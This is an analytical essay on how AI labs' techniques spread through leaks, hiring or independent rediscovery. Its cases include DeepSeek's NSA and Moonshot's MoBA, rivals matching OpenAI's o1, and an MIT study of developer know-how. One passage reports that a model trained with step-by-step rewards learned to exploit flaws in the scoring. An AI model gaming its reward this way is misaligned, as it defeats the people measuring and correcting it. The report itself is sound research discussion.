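Lu and colleagues at Moonshot submitted their paper at 14:06 UTC on 18 February. DeepSeek probably submitted its paper a day or two earlier, because the preprint server numbers papers in order of arrival and DeepSeek's is about 2,100 places ahead. By then it was far too late for Moonshot to copy the paper, because Kimi was already using MoBA for long requests. DeepSeek had already trained its test model on more than 260 billion tokens. Any leak must therefore have happened well before February.

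The shared release date is weaker evidence for or against a leak than it looks, because a company can use a method for months and then rush to publish when it sees that a rival is about to get the credit.

DeepSeek's paper has 15 authors and Moonshot's has 25. No one is on both lists, and the two teams had different university partners. Author lists don't show where people used to work or whom they talk to, so a leak remains possible, but the papers contain no sign of one.

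The papers show that both teams had read much of the same research. Both cite Quest, a 2024 method that already picked blocks of text separately for each token. Lu and colleagues describe Quest as MoBA with smaller blocks and a different way of summarising them. Quest's designers applied it to models that had finished training, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot trained models to work with sparse attention. Zhang's *The Sparse Attention Landscape* (2026) traces years of published work leading up to NSA, including models that read only a window of recent text.

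DeepSeek's paper reports failed attempts to build on this research. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a scoring rule like Quest's, and another with a learned rule similar to SeerAttention. Both did worse than NSA.

Moonshot seems to have started instead from the *mixture of experts*, a design in which a model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. MoBA treats blocks of text as if they were those subnetworks. Qiu, who co-wrote *MoBA*, connects the method in slides to FastMoE, a system for training mixture-of-experts models that Qiu and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, helped write in 2021.

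The most striking similarity is that both methods choose text in blocks. Graphics chips read neighbouring pieces of memory much faster than scattered ones, so a method that picked single tokens from all over the text would lose much of its speed advantage. Any team trying to make sparse attention fast on those chips would therefore have a strong reason to use blocks.

Moonshot also learned from DeepSeek's published work. Lu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 2024 paper on mixtures of experts as a reason to try smaller blocks, and they compare the block that MoBA always reads to the experts that DeepSeek's design always uses. The two methods were therefore not wholly independent, but Moonshot only had to read a paper to make the connection. The most likely explanation is that the two labs worked separately from the same published research.

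### The theory of multiple discovery

Historians and sociologists use the term *multiples* for discoveries that two or more people make independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases in an article that asked whether inventions are inevitable.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), arguing that multiples are the normal case and that discoveries with a single author are the ones that need explaining. John Hedley Brooke summarises one of the better arguments for this, which is that scientists care so much about publishing first because they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon. On this argument, a discovery with one author would have become a multiple if it had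 been published later. Merton (1963) added that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had been pointing out multiples for a century and a half, which made the theory itself a kind of multiple.

Derek de Solla Price and Dean Keith Simonton expressed the idea mathematically. Suppose many groups are searching a field, each has a small chance of finding any particular result, and no group affects the others. The number that find a given result then follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard formula for counting rare, independent events. If the average number is μ, the probability that exactly k groups find the result is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!.

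The table applies this to 1,000 results that are waiting to be found.

| Average number of finders (μ) | Nobody finds | One group finds | Several groups find | Share of found results that are multiples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 951 | 48 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 368 | 368 | 264 | 42% |
| 3 | 50 | 149 | 801 | 84% |

At an average of one, 632 results are discovered and 264 of them (42%) are multiples, yet more than a third of all the results stay undiscovered. Multiples can therefore be common even when discoveries are far from inevitable.

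A lab with a secret needs to know the chance that at least one other group finds the same result. In this model the chance is 1 − e^(−μ), or 63% at an average of one and 95% at an average of three. It is higher than the share in the table because a result with four finders counts once in the table but four times here, once for each group.

The model's assumptions are unrealistic in ways that matter. It gives every result the same average, although more people work on an obviously important problem than on an obscure one. It also treats the groups as independent, although they read the same papers and may drop a project when somebody else publishes first. Results that nobody finds aren't recorded, so researchers can't easily check the first column.

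Critics also object that many listed multiples differ in substance. The more loosely historians describe a discovery, the more people will count as having made it. NSA and MoBA are a multiple if the discovery is training a model to read only relevant blocks of text, but not if it is NSA's combination of summaries, selected blocks and recent text.

### How often it happens

Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's show that independent discovery happens but not how often, because nobody lists the discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that come closer to a full count. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. Assuming that people were on average halfway through their projects, Clancy puts the risk of being beaten at some point during a project at about 2.5%. In structural biology,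 where researchers register nearly all their finished models of proteins, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the American patent office suggest a rate of only 0.02% for patents.

These rates are much lower than you would expect if AI labs rediscover one another's secrets quickly. At 2.5% a year, the average wait for a second discovery would be 40 years. The rival in the invented example from the beginning needs only twelve months, and an average wait of a year means about a 63% chance of success within any given year. If AI secrets were rediscovered as slowly as ordinary scientific results, hiring would decide whether a rival got them soon.

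But important problems attract far more attention. Among proteins, the most popular group drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one, and researchers could largely tell beforehand which proteins would matter. Clancy suggests a rate of perhaps 10% a year for important papers, and concludes that independent discovery is likely when people can see in advance that an idea will be valuable. Everybody in AI could see that long texts took a lot of computing power to process, and several well-funded teams were working full-time on the problem. Far fewer people would be looking for an odd but useful trick for filtering training data, so a rival might not find it for years unless it hired somebody who knew it.

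Past cases of scientific isolation give another reason to doubt that rivals rediscover everything. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. Scientists on the two sides drifted towards different topics instead of making the same discoveries. Soviet and American mathematics also grew apart during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. If AI labs were sealed off from one another, they would probably diverge too. Their convergence suggests that information is moving between them, though it may move mostly through published papers.

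### An older case: the variational autoencoder

In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and to generate new images from such numbers. In January 2014 Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, posted essentially the same method.

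The network makes a random draw partway through, and the usual training method can't pass corrections back through it. Both teams solved this by drawing the noise separately and then calculating m + s × noise, where the network computes m and s. Corrections can pass back through the multiplication and addition. The teams presented the method differently, and Kingma and Welling later acknowledged that the DeepMind group had worked independently.

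The university was about a month ahead of the company. The experiments used small images, such as handwritten digits, so neither team needed much computing power. DeepMind could not have protected the idea by stopping its staff from leaving, because people in Amsterdam already had it.

### How to tell a leak from a rediscovery

Outsiders can look for several kinds of evidence when two labs converge, though each can mislead.

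If a recruit brought the method, the new lab should start using it after the recruit arrives, with enough time in between to build and train a model. But rivals hire from each other so often that a hire nearly always comes first. If a lab hires someone from a particular rival every two months on average, at random times, 95% of six-month periods will contain at least one such hire. A recent hire is therefore almost no evidence that a recruit brought the method. To test whether recruits bring methods with them, researchers would have to compare methods whose developers had just left for the rival with similar methods whose developers had stayed, much as Singh and Agrawal did with patents.

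Two teams may independently choose blocks because they run efficiently on chips, but they are less likely to choose the same arbitrary setting independently. NSA and MoBA differ in block size, scoring and most other details, which counts against direct copying. Someone could still have passed on just the general idea in conversation.

A matching detail can also be hard to interpret. *像素级对标？*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that a Moonshot researcher noticed an unusual setting shared by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a new model from its rival Zhipu. Both models use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed amount of memory, and both limit how much of that memory the model can erase at each step. The limit was −5 in both, so the model keeps at least 0.67% of the old information at each step.

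The article argues that the range of stable values is narrow enough that good teams would reach the same number independently. It adds that Zhipu was probably experimenting with nearby values and adopted this one after Moonshot published it, less than a month before Zhipu's release. Since −5 is a round number and was already public, the match doesn't show that anybody leaked a secret.

If labs without staff links converge as fast as labs with them, hiring is probably not what drives convergence. American and Chinese labs make a useful comparison because they exchange fewer people than labs in San Francisco do. Nanduru (*Flash-MSA*, 2026) knows of no Western lab that has adopted multi-head latent attention, even though its details are public and DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models use it. That would be consistent with know-how spreading best through personal contact. But the leading American labs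 don't disclose their designs, so they may already be using this method.

Labs' designs can also diverge again. *LeanSparse* (2026) describes a DeepSeek V4 model that still selects parts of a compressed text, as NSA did. Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead combines linear attention with ordinary full attention. If the two companies were regularly obtaining each other's secrets in 2025, that did not keep their designs similar.

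The case for a leak depends partly on whether public papers already pointed toward the method, as they clearly did for sparse attention. When most of a method is already in print, independent discovery is easy to believe, and someone alleging a leak needs better evidence. A leak is much more plausible if a rival suddenly adopts something with no hint of it in published papers.

Sometimes a rival needs to learn only that a method can work. In late 2023, another Chinese company, MiniMax, considered building its main model around linear attention, which nobody had proved at that scale. 李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, reports that Zhong Yiran, the researcher proposing the idea, was almost certain it would succeed. Zhong guessed that MiniMax's founder gave it only a 50% chance, and the attempt would take more than 80% of the company's research resources. Credible news that another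 lab had succeeded would have made the decision far easier, even without any details. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 gave rivals this kind of news.

No single test is enough to decide whether two similar methods were discovered independently. For NSA and MoBA, the published precursors and the differences in detail favour independent discovery, and the different starting points add some support.

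### What rediscovery means for outsiders

Secrecy doesn't keep a method from rivals who soon discover it themselves, even when nobody changes jobs. In the invented example, outsiders couldn't find the method themselves and had to wait for publication in month 24. Suppose instead that both outsiders and the rival would find it independently in month 12. The rival still gets it in month 9 by hiring, so outsiders are only three months behind, entirely because of the hiring. If both would find it independently in month 6, there is no gap.

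Outside researchers kept up with the companies on sparse attention. Guangxuan Xiao and Song Han of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had helped to write Quest before either company's paper appeared. In November 2025, they and two MIT colleagues worked out why MoBA succeeds or fails at finding the right blocks (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*). They found that smaller blocks helped, as did a small change that made relevant keys easier to detect. They also wrote software to run small blocks efficiently and trained models from scratch that matched full attention. Han also worked at Nvidia, so the team was not purely academic. Nanduru, however, had no connection to MiniMax and used rented chips to write efficient training software for the company's sparse attention method.

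A well-funded university could have run even DeepSeek's largest test. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses. DeepSeek's test model used 3 billion of its 27 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 270 billion tokens, so training took about 5 × 10²¹ operations. One Nvidia H100 chip might need 3,000 to 7,000 hours for that, and 64 of them might need a few days. Training the comparison model too would roughly double the computation, and failed attempts would add more.

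Other findings appear only at a scale that outsiders can't afford. MiniMax's first model with purely linear attention had about 15 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as an ordinary one, but larger versions had trouble finding exact details in long texts. MiniMax ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before it committed to a model of 456 billion parameters, in which every eighth layer used full attention. A later, larger model with a similar mixture did worse on problems that take several steps of reasoning, a weakness that earlier tests had missed. MiniMax returned to full attention for its M2 model, then turned to sparse attention in 2026.

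A university team that stopped at 15 billion parameters could easily have concluded that linear attention was ready to replace ordinary attention. MiniMax's rivals could have found the problem at larger scale by running their own experiments, but outsiders had to wait for someone to tell them. Secrecy about results like these puts outsiders furthest behind, whether or not anybody changes jobs. A university may find an idea that is cheap to test as soon as a company does, and it will usually publish what it finds.

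## Reasoning models: how rivals matched OpenAI's o1 within months

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. By the end of February 2025, six other developers had released reasoning models. Three of the six are Chinese and recruit from a largely separate pool of researchers. OpenAI had kept the details of o1 even from many of its own staff, so strict secrecy held these rivals back for less than six months once they knew that a method existed.

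### What OpenAI disclosed

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out what researchers call a *chain of thought*, in which it splits the problem into steps, checks them and tries something else if an approach fails. Every token takes computation, so a model that writes thousands of them before answering uses far more computation on a problem than one that answers immediately.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed o1's general approach, large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought. Two charts showed that accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students, rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, and o1 solved 74%.

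OpenAI's announcement of o1 didn't disclose the algorithm, training data or costs. OpenAI also hid the model's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. It said it wanted to monitor unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation without showing the public unfiltered text, and it also cited "competitive advantage". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

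### The followers

| Date | Developer | Model | Days after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 27 November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 76 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 130 |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | 158 |
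| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

DeepSeek (2024) claimed that its November preview matched o1-preview, the early version OpenAI released in September, in mathematics. It also published a chart, much like one of OpenAI's, showing that accuracy rose with longer reasoning. In *QwQ*, Willison (2024) described the model from Alibaba's Qwen team as "clearly inspired" by o1. Moonshot released a mathematics model in November and a visual reasoning model in December, according to LongPort. DeepSeek and Moonshot then published their January papers within hours of each other, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Reinforcement Learning Works!* noted.

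R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. On the AIME mathematics exam, R1 scored 79.8% and Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%, while OpenAI reported 79.2% for the December version of o1. R1 was slightly behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and well behind on a test of factual recall (30.1% against 47.0%).

OpenAI's lead was longer than it looks when counted from o1's announcement, because OpenAI had the model working before then. OpenAI also announced a stronger successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. Rivals that had matched o1 had therefore not necessarily caught up with what OpenAI knew by then.

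### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded each answer for a correct result and for keeping its workings separate from the final answer. Training then made the model more likely to write the answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to write the others.

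DeepSeek calls this algorithm *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). Each answer i has a reward rᵢ and an *advantage* Aᵢ, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the program gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training reinforces the first and fourth answers and discourages the other two.

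If only one of the four is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The developer therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

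Two further terms in the formula keep training stable. One limits how much a single answer can change the model in one update, and the other penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

Guo and colleagues trained the model for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers gave it no examples of good reasoning, but its written reasoning grew longer, and late in training it began to write "wait" much more often when it went back over a step in that reasoning.

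GRPO was probably not essential. The usual alternative, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO does without that second model, but in DeepSeek's comparison, carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well. A rival that didn't know about GRPO could have built a reasoning model by rewarding correct answers on a large enough scale.

The first model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 examples, trained the base model on those, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

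DeepSeek put the cost of all this at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### What the published recipe leaves out

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero and the code to run them, but not the code it used to train them. Its paper on R1 gives the number of training questions in each subject, including 26,000 in mathematics, but not the questions. The version that *Nature* published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, came with only samples of the data. Anyone who wants to repeat the work has to collect questions, write programs to check the answers, and get the training to run on hundreds of chips at once.

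*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls for developers to document their data in a standard form and submit to independent audits. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, was more satisfied, saying in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand".

The paper also reports what failed, which a rival usually learns only by hiring someone from the lab. DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, but steps were hard to define and to check, and the model could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. It also tried the kind of tree search that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used to choose moves, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search got stuck.

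Early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters also failed. The models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores hardly improved. The method began to work well at 32 billion parameters. A university that had tried it only on the smaller models might reasonably have dropped it.

### Earlier papers and the news that it worked

Most of the idea behind o1 was public before its release. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. STaR learned only from successes and used short reasoning, but it was otherwise close to what DeepSeek did.

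OpenAI itself published research in 2023 on *process supervision*, which rewards each correct step of a solution, not just the final answer. DeepSeek introduced the GRPO algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. So DeepSeek already had the algorithm and a team that knew how to use it on mathematics problems.

Public ideas can still be hard to combine. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that many of the engineering techniques behind DeepSeek's models were not new, but that combining them successfully was a remarkable feat.

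The papers also left open whether the approach would keep improving with much more training, and o1 showed that it would. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that reinforcement learning will produce strong reasoning in a large model. It believes small models are certain to fail if the idea is wrong, and 60% likely to fail even if it is right. If its small models fail, it should lower its estimate to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50), or 37.5%, and it might well use its chips for something else. OpenAI's two charts would have raised that estimate nearly to 100%, although they contained no usable detail about the method.

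OpenAI couldn't sell o1 without revealing this part of the secret. Customers had to know that the model was better at mathematics, and they could see that it took time to think.

### Distillation

A rival can also learn by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers, ideally including the reasoning steps. Guo and colleagues showed how effective this is by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning alone, compared with 72.6% after training on examples prepared with the help of DeepSeek's larger reasoning models, which cost much less.

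In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" but didn't describe it, Fortune (2025) reported.

When *Nature*'s referees reviewed the paper, DeepSeek responded to the accusation by telling them that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not included those answers on purpose. DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. If that is right, the pages could have contained answers from GPT-4 but not from o1.

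DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. After about 10,000 steps, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. On the 2025 problems, which could not have been in the training data, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

This is good evidence that the method works without copying o1, but it can't show what went into R1, because DeepSeek has not published the model's data. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could be, according to a *Nature* news article reprinted by Scientific American. Lewis Tunstall, a referee at the AI company Hugging Face, was not completely sure, but thought other labs' attempts to repeat the work showed that DeepSeek probably didn't need OpenAI's examples.

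Both companies may be right. DeepSeek could have trained an earlier model on ChatGPT's answers and still have worked out the reinforcement learning by itself. OpenAI's accusation would then be true but wouldn't explain how DeepSeek learned to train a reasoning model. OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought, the most useful material for distillation, so rivals couldn't get it just by asking o1 questions.

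### Hiring and independent discovery

DeepSeek and Alibaba released previews after 69 and 76 days, sooner than Google (98 days), xAI (158) and Anthropic (165), which share a labour market with OpenAI. Moonshot's k1.5 came after 130 days, later than Google but before xAI and Anthropic. If hiring was the main way the method spread, the labs that could most easily recruit from OpenAI should have caught up first.

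The comparison covers six companies, and release dates depend on more than what a lab knows. A lab may spend months on testing, or wait to include reasoning in its next big model. Some American labs were also doing related work before o1. Google DeepMind was already looking into having models think for longer, according to Ramirez-Camara, and *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* notes that Anthropic's chatbot had been generating some hidden reasoning. The dates therefore show that a lab could match o1 quickly without access to OpenAI's former staff, but they don't rule out that hiring helped the American labs.

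The hiring explanation fits poorly with John Schulman's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024, about five weeks before the o1 announcement. Schulman was a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead inventor of PPO, and few people could have brought a rival more knowledge of reinforcement learning. Yet Anthropic was the last of the six labs to release a reasoning model. Schulman may have helped Anthropic a great deal, but not enough to put it ahead of labs that hadn't made a similar hire.

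The Chinese labs' known links to America are mostly through universities. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and worked with the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, according to Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5*. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. There is no public evidence that anyone at these labs talked privately with somebody at OpenAI, though these facts don't rule it out.

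The strongest testimony for independent discovery comes from Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders. On 28 January 2025 he congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that its researchers had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1 and could compare that with DeepSeek's paper to judge whether the ideas were similar. He was less able to judge whether DeepSeek had found them independently, because he had no knowledge of its internal work. Still, OpenAI was complaining about distillation that same week and had little reason to be generous to DeepSeek.

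Some of the other tests for telling a leak from a rediscovery are harder to apply. Nobody outside OpenAI knows o1's settings, so outsiders can't check whether o1 and R1 share an arbitrary number. R1 and k1.5 can be compared with each other. Their papers came out on the same day, and both teams did without tree search and step-by-step rewards. They could have made that choice independently, because DeepSeek had tried both methods and found that they didn't help, and another competent team would probably have found the same.

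DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, while Moonshot first trained its model on long worked examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* adds that Moonshot scheduled its training problems by difficulty and gradually allowed longer answers.

So much had already been published that the Chinese labs most likely worked from public research and learned from o1 which part of it to pursue. This is the case where D is small in the invented example at the beginning. Stricter hiring rules would have helped OpenAI little, because labs that hired none of its staff matched o1 within months.

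A prepared team needed at most a few months to match o1, and DeepSeek may have needed less. Guo and colleagues write that they experimented on Qwen2-Math-7B "prior to the launch" of o1. They may mean only that the model predates o1. If they mean the experiments, DeepSeek was already working on the same approach before OpenAI announced o1.

### How soon outsiders could use the method

The basic idea was public before DeepSeek released R1. Two months earlier, in November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released Tülu 3, a set of models it had trained partly by rewarding answers a program could check. It also published a description of the method, along with the data and code. The models didn't develop long chains of thought, but this kind of reward was the main component of R1's training too.

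Other researchers reproduced DeepSeek's method within days of its publication. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, announced their reproduction, TinyZero, on 24 January 2025. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to search for solutions and check them, while a version with half a billion parameters only guessed. The team put the cost at less than $30.

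At almost the same time, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score on AIME, a 30-question test, doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%, or from five correct answers to ten.

A second Berkeley project, DeepScaleR, spent about $4,500 in February training a model with 1.5 billion parameters and raised its AIME score from 28.8% to 43.1%. The team started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from its own reasoning data, so the low price depended on work that DeepSeek had paid for.

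Distillation alone was even cheaper. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model called s1 on 1,000 problems, with workings they collected from Google's reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. OpenAI had hidden o1's workings to prevent this kind of copying, but by then Google and DeepSeek were showing theirs. DeepSeek's licence even allows people to train other models on R1's outputs, as Lambert pointed out on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

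These small reproductions can be misleading. Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington later trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics benchmark still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Other model families did not improve in the same way. Some of the gain on Qwen models therefore comes from training bringing out skills they already have. That weakens the evidence from Hong Kong, and perhaps also DeepSeek's own test on an older Qwen model.

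None of these university teams reproduced R1 itself. DeepSeek used 512 chips for more than eight days to train R1-Zero alone. A university could avoid the $6 million by starting from DeepSeek's published base model, and a rich one could pay the remaining $294,000. But it would still lack the training code, most of the questions, and engineers who have run reinforcement learning on a 671-billion-parameter model. Even DeepSeek got a 32-billion-parameter model to only 47.0% with reinforcement learning alone, so outsiders who could not afford to train a larger model needed distillation to do better.

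Outsiders could still download a strong reasoning model, read its reasoning in full and change its weights, and safety researchers went on to experiment with it. Tunstall argued that it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks unless developers share much of how they make them. OpenAI had shared very little about how it made o1.

The case therefore counts against the claim that secrecy permanently excludes outsiders. They got a detailed recipe from DeepSeek's paper 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, compared with 24 months in the invented example. DeepSeek released the finished model the same day as the paper. It was at least two months ahead of outsiders, because it had released a preview in November. But universities could learn from the paper as soon as the developers of Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could.

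Decisions by two Chinese companies made this possible for outsiders. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has emphasised a culture of openness in interviews and wanted to prove to Chinese engineers that a domestic team could produce "hardcore innovation". Moonshot published a detailed paper but did not release its model weights.

When several rivals work out a lab's secret method, it is hard to keep from the public, because only one of them has to publish it. If each of the six that followed OpenAI had a one-in-three chance of publishing its method, and each decided independently, the chance that none would publish would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. But companies watch one another, and a new law or a shared fear of misuse could lead them all to stop publishing. If DeepSeek and Moonshot alone had withheld their methods, outsiders would have had Tülu 3, the older papers and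 a few downloadable models, but no account of how to train a model as strong as o1.

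## A study of 809 language models: know-how that stays inside companies

Rivals matched o1 within months, but a method like o1's is only part of what a developer knows about training. If hiring and the other routes spread all of this know-how, two developers with the same compute should produce equally good models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some developers consistently got more out of their compute than others, so something that improves models had not spread to everyone.

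### How the study separates know-how from compute

Mertens and colleagues took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and corrected it for guessing. They estimated training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

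Here y is the share of questions that the model gets right. The left side is the *log-odds* of a right answer, which is zero at 50% and can rise or fall without limit. The models are divided into three release periods, and the period term is the same for all models in a period, so it captures progress that everybody shared. The developer term is the same for all of one company's models, and the remainder is what is specific to a single model.

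The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would lift a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

A developer's advantage can then be expressed as the multiple of compute that would raise the score by the same amount, which is 10^(advantage/β). If the advantage is 0.5 and β is 0.79, a rival without whatever produces that advantage would need 10^(0.5/0.79), or about 4.3, times as much compute to match it.

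By the same conversion, shared progress meant that a developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last period, which began in July 2024. All of this gain had arrived by the middle period, so shared progress in the study was far from steady.

### How much the developer matters

Compute, period and developer together explain 53% of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues split this total among the three factors using a *Shapley decomposition*, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, the developer alone explains 20%, and both together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it goes in first and 30 if it goes in second, so its share is the average, 35%, which leaves 15% for the developer.

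In the real data, compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% across the 122 models from ten major developers. Developer effects explain 14–18% in these samples. Their share reaches 34% when Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models into two halves by size, because models within each half differ less in compute.

The table gives each major developer's advantage over small developers, with the standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) in brackets.

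| Developer | Advantage in log-odds | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 times |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 61 times |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 times |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 times |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 times |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 times |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 times |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 times |
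| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 times |

Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company 01.AI have the clearest advantages, and none of them is among the labs whose secrets are usually at issue. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are close in efficiency, with xAI only about 1.5 times as efficient as Anthropic. Taken at face value, this supports the argument that hiring spreads know-how, since these three recruit from one another and seem to know about the same amount.

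But the study can't measure OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI well. Major developers needed more than three models to qualify, except for these three companies, so the study probably includes three or fewer models from each. OpenAI's standard error is so large that its true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to about 550.

Models from a single company also vary a great deal in how much they get from their compute. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release period. Some of this variation comes from specialisation, because a model tuned for programming may do poorly on a general exam, and some probably comes from experiment and luck. The average of three models could therefore easily be five times too high or too low, even if the compute figures were perfect.

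The 41-fold range also gives companies reason not to expect too much from hiring. Colleagues at one company can legally share code and data, and their models still turn out very unequal. A recruit who joins a rival without the old employer's code or data is unlikely to make the rival's models match the old employer's.

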